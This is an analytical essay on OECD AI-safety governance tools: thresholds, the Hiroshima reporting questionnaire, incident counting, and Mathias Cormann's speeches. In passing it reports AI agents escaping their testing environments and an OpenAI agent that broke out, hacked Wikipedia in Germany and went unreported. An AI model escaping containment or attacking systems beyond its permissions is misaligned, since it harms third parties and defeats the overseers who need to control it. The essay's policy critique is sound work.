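A compute threshold is the easiest to apply. Under the EU's law, a developer whose model passes the limit has to notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. But computation is a poor measure of danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it.

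A capability threshold takes more work. The developer has to name the ability it fears, design tests for it and run them on each new model. If the tests find the ability, the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough or hold the model back. Most published company frameworks work roughly like this and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI autonomy. The difficulty is that the tests can miss an ability that a model has.

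*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2025), by Eunseo Dana Choi and Dylan Rogers, reports that participants in Paris argued about whether AI could ever have risk thresholds like those in aviation. Aircraft engineers have decades of accident data. Frontier models are new, change constantly and do many different things, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to wait for complete data, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, unlike a nuclear reactor, which has one main job.

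Karine Perset, who led the OECD's AI division, presented its survey on thresholds at the same session. The OECD and its research partners had invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They were most opposed to AI companies alone setting them (−1.43), and also opposed governments alone doing so (−0.42).

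Respondents agreed much less about what should follow a breach. Most wanted the company to make it public and inform the main parties concerned, but they split over whether crossing a capability threshold should decide if development stops. Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of outside oversight. They averaged 0.5 on telling an independent public body about a breach of a capability threshold, while everyone else averaged 1.33. The two groups took opposite sides on average over using computation to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, with private-sector respondents at −0.17 and the rest at 0.79.

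Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have overstated their popularity. In addition, about 70% of the invitations went to the OECD's own network of experts.

Neither the survey nor the write-up of the session recommends a threshold, and the open questions Choi and Rogers list include what to do when a system crosses one. Meanwhile, at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Where these frameworks contain thresholds, the companies have usually set them themselves, the arrangement the OECD's experts liked least.

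In December 2026 the OECD's AI blog published a guest post, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, that cast doubt on the use of thresholds to manage AI risk. It began with a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their testing environments. Catherine Régis and her two co-authors argued that a risk threshold requires governments to estimate how likely and how severe an AI harm will be, which they often cannot do. They also argued that a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use, which is a problem for capability thresholds. They wanted governments to put more effort into making society resilient, so that unpredicted failures do less damage.

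## The reporting tools Cormann promoted for AI safety

Shortly before Cormann told the Paris roundtable that the world needed a governance framework for safe AI, the OECD launched a small part of one, a questionnaire in which developers describe how they manage the risks of their systems. Cormann has also promoted a common way of recording AI incidents and hazards. Both tools produce information but give no one the power to stop a dangerous model.

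### The Hiroshima questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. By the end of the year the G7 had adopted the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 voluntary actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024 the G7 promised to monitor, with the OECD's help, how companies applied the code, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), an independent study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues.

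The OECD tested a draft in mid-2024 and launched the finished version on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Thirteen developers had already pledged to complete it: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. The OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April. In the OECD's announcement, Cormann said transparency and comparable reporting would build trust in AI systems, and that letting companies share their practices would contribute to responsible development. His argument makes sense if the reports give people good reasons to trust the systems.

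The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered risk assessment, security, public documentation, internal governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. Most questions were open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. Organisations can take part if they are based in an OECD or GPAI member country, or in one that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. This excludes DeepSeek and other developers based in China.

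The OECD publishes every report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. OECD staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance", according to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations attest that their own answers are accurate. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information or acting contrary to what it reported. But because OECD staff don't verify the answers, they would probably have to learn of the problem from someone else.

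### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

The risk assessment section of OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a good example of a full answer. Asked first how it classifies risks, OpenAI replied that it grades its models' capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model graded "High" or further develops one graded "Critical". Experts had discussed capability thresholds of this kind in Paris.

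OpenAI then described how it looks for dangerous abilities. Before releasing a model, it tests whether the model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks and how well the model can act on its own. Before launching GPT-4o, its flagship model of 2024, it gave versions to more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who tried to make the model misbehave. The American and British AI safety institutes and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo, had also tested its models. When asked about its measurements, OpenAI acknowledged that some risks are hard to quantify and that a score may stop being valid as a system changes.

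OpenAI's answers describe at what point it would hold a model back and who else has examined its models. But the answers on risk assessment do not include the test result that would make a model "High", any model's grade, or an example of a release that OpenAI delayed. Some of that information may be in the technical documents OpenAI links to.

Anthropic filed its report on the same day, but its whole answer to the question about classifying risks is one sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's website. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most of the other questions the same way. It runs to 10 pages, compared with 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026). Anthropic can change the website after filing, and readers cannot easily compare its answers with OpenAI's, though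 the website may well contain everything the OECD asked for.

However, a report's length is a poor guide to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates the safety practices of leading developers, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade.

The first reports were hard to compare in other ways too. Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of them and found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also noted wide variation and attributed part of it to the questionnaire's loose structure.

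On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which combines tick-boxes with written answers and separates model developers from the companies that use their models. It also includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Of the first 31 organisations to use the new version, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight describe looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. Figures like these would have been difficult to extract from the first reports. However, they are based on what organisations say they do and do not show whether the practices work.

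The OECD had also begun to describe the purpose of the questionnaire differently. At the launch in 2025, Cormann said that companies could demonstrate their focus on "safety, accountability, and transparency" and so contribute to responsible development. In the OECD's (2026) announcement of version 2.0, his deputy Yasushi Masaki used almost the same sentence, but he replaced "safety" with "security" and gave the expected result as "the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes". A change of wording in a press release is weak evidence, but it fits the new version's main aim of attracting small and medium-sized companies.

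### Who reports and who does not

By the end of November 2026, the OECD's website listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. All 13 original volunteers kept their promise, although Amazon's report did not appear until the end of October 2025. Several important developers are missing from the list.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
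| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Meta's absence is surprising because it helped develop the questionnaire. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on how Meta would report a serious AI incident, so its answers would have been useful.

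Pledges have become less reliable as the OECD has collected more of them. The OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had promised to complete version 2.0, and roughly 20 of them had done so six months later. The others can still report at any time, and the OECD will use reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. SoftBank and Preferred Networks have not reported since April 2025, and under the OECD's rules, organisations can be dropped from the list of participants after more than a year without reporting.

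The 2026 reports come from a wide range of organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Such organisations need to manage AI risks and may learn from how others do it. But only a handful of the reports come from companies that build the most capable models, so growth in the total is a poor measure of oversight of frontier AI.

Whether a company reports may not be a reliable sign of how careful it is. The top three developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have all taken part, while xAI, which has not, fell from fourth place to seventh. However, Meta rose from sixth to fourth without filing anything.

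### Counting incidents from the news

The other tool Cormann promoted, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, deals with what happens after an AI system goes wrong. It is a public database built from news coverage, so the OECD can run it without waiting for companies or regulators to submit information.

In Belgrade in December 2024, Cormann said that generative AI incidents and hazards "reported by reputable news outlets" had increased 53-fold since late 2022, according to the OECD's text of his speech. The starting point explains much of the increase, because few people used generative AI, and few journalists wrote about it, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Cormann did not give the underlying numbers, and a 53-fold increase could mean a rise from 2 events to 106 or from 20 to 1,060.

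Cormann used a more informative figure in New Delhi in February 2026. The monthly average of AI incidents and hazards in the media rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). That is about three and a half times as many, or growth of roughly 50% a year. The figure covers all kinds of AI, so it starts from a much larger base than the Belgrade figure.

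Harm may not have increased by the same amount. Journalists became far more interested in AI over those three years, so a newspaper could report a chatbot's mistake in 2025 that none would have covered in 2022. The count also includes hazards, which have not yet harmed anyone, and gives every event the same weight, from an embarrassing fake video to a death.

More people were also using AI. The share of firms using it in OECD countries grew from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to figures quoted in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* Even if each use of AI had stayed equally risky, the number of incidents would still have gone up. That would be a real increase in harm, but would not mean the systems had become more dangerous.

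The count can also miss harm, because journalists cannot report a failure that a company keeps to itself. Even serious events may hardly affect the total. The same blog post, for example, links to a single entry in the monitor for the escapes of AI agents developed by Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google.

So the figures are good evidence that AI failures get much more coverage, but weaker evidence of how much damage AI does. Both times, Cormann was careful to say that the rise was in events the media had reported.

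The common reporting framework could eventually provide better data. The OECD released it in early 2025, about two months after Cormann proposed it in Belgrade. It is meant to support both mandatory and voluntary reports, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If regulators and companies in different countries described incidents in the same format, governments could combine their reports and look for patterns, including in cases that never reached the news. But the framework does not oblige anyone to report, so governments would have to require reports or companies would have to volunteer them.

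### Cormann in New Delhi

Cormann spoke twice on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris summit. The fullest records are transcripts on Digital Watch, a digital policy website. They often have "II" where Cormann must have said "AI", so it seems that software produced them and individual words may be wrong.

The OECD (2026) had announced his keynote with a title about "harnessing the opportunities" of AI. He began with productivity and investment, and said the OECD helped governments write policies that favour innovation, adoption and safety. On risk, he gave the incident figures and mentioned the common reporting framework. He described the Hiroshima questionnaire as a way to promote transparency and accountability, and said the OECD was updating it for smaller companies. As in Belgrade, he did not mention loss of human control or AI-assisted weapons.

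Later that day, on a panel about frontier AI safety, he went further than in any of his earlier recorded remarks on AI. "Occasionally we should slow down," he said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He added that at times "we should actually pause" to test and audit systems and share information, and admitted that this was not always popular.

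Cormann did not say who should pause or for how long, so his words could mean anything from a company delaying a product by a month to an international halt to the training of frontier models. His reasoning suggests something closer to the first. He argued that people will not widely adopt AI tools they do not trust, so time spent on testing eventually helps adoption. The audience may also have influenced his remarks, since Stuart Russell's association co-hosted the panel and Cormann had not talked about slowing down in his keynote.

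The moderator, Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, asked what safety infrastructure governments should build first and whether an international incident response centre should be a priority. Cormann chose coordinated transparency and incident reporting. He called the Hiroshima questionnaire "a promising step" and wanted companies to share more about failures and near misses. He said the common reporting framework could grow over time into a response centre that coordinates alerts between governments and AI labs. Companies that reported in good faith would not face commercial or legal penalties.

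Companies probably need that protection if they are to volunteer bad news. Aviation authorities often offer something similar to pilots who report near misses. However, some failures deserve a penalty, and a company could report an incident early to avoid one. Cormann did not discuss which failures should still be penalised. The idea of a centre also came from Donahoe's question, and he described it as a possibility rather than a plan.

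He had said much of this before and during the Paris summit. He still wanted countries to take consistent approaches and still saw trust as the main reason for safety work, but the pause and the response centre were new. He did not repeat his Paris call for a "generalised governance framework" in either New Delhi transcript. He spoke instead of a "more coherent better coordinated approach", which governments would accept more easily but which would be harder to measure.

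Cormann later argued in Euronews' *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation* (September 2026) that Europe would gain from AI only if it moved quickly to support adoption. He could consistently want European firms to adopt AI faster and developers to test new models for longer, but the two goals will sometimes conflict.

### Can voluntary reports restrain developers?

The obvious objection to Cormann's approach is that a company can describe excellent practices and then ignore them, or decline to report at all. No agency can enforce the Hiroshima questionnaire. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, made a related point on the same New Delhi panel, saying that even the best standards and laws are only "strong on paper" without an agency that can enforce them.

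OpenAI's experience supports the objection. In its 2025 report, the company said it used incident reports to identify risks and described several ways for outsiders to report problems. In spring 2026, one of its AI agents broke out and hacked Wikipedia in Germany, and the breakout went unreported. OpenAI said in September that it was reviewing how it reports such events and would publish a reporting framework, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). Its answers to the OECD may have been true, but they did not ensure that the company would report an incident.

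Defenders of the questionnaire can reply that it was meant to make practices comparable, so that customers, researchers and governments can see who is falling behind, and was never meant to restrain anyone directly. Regulators could then turn the best practices into law. Version 2.0 has made useful comparison more plausible, at least for the organisations that take part. But companies may not welcome being compared. Bogen and colleagues recount that researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections when they proposed scoring the reports.

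The OECD's reporting tools are connected with binding rules, but so far most of the influence seems to run from the rules to the reporting. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions touch on matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions, or slightly under half of the total, align strongly or partly with the rules. The main benefit CeSIA describes is that companies can reuse evidence they prepared for the EU when they answer the OECD. Hersey likewise noticed that the companies' first reports stressed EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

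The questionnaire does add publicity to the EU's rules, because companies can use it to publish a version of the evidence they prepared for European regulators, which people in countries with no AI law can also read. Some participants also told the OECD that filling it in had helped them internally, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. For example, it can get departments that rarely talk to each other to agree on who is responsible for a risk. These effects are worthwhile, but no example has surfaced of a developer delaying or changing a frontier model because of the questionnaire.

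The OECD has sometimes claimed more than the reports can support. In September 2025 it announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" (OECD 2025). Its evidence was the developers' own reports, which nobody had checked.

Stronger verification would be the most useful improvement. Bogen and colleagues recommend it, and the experts in the OECD's survey on thresholds also favoured it. Governments could also require the missing developers to answer the same questions.
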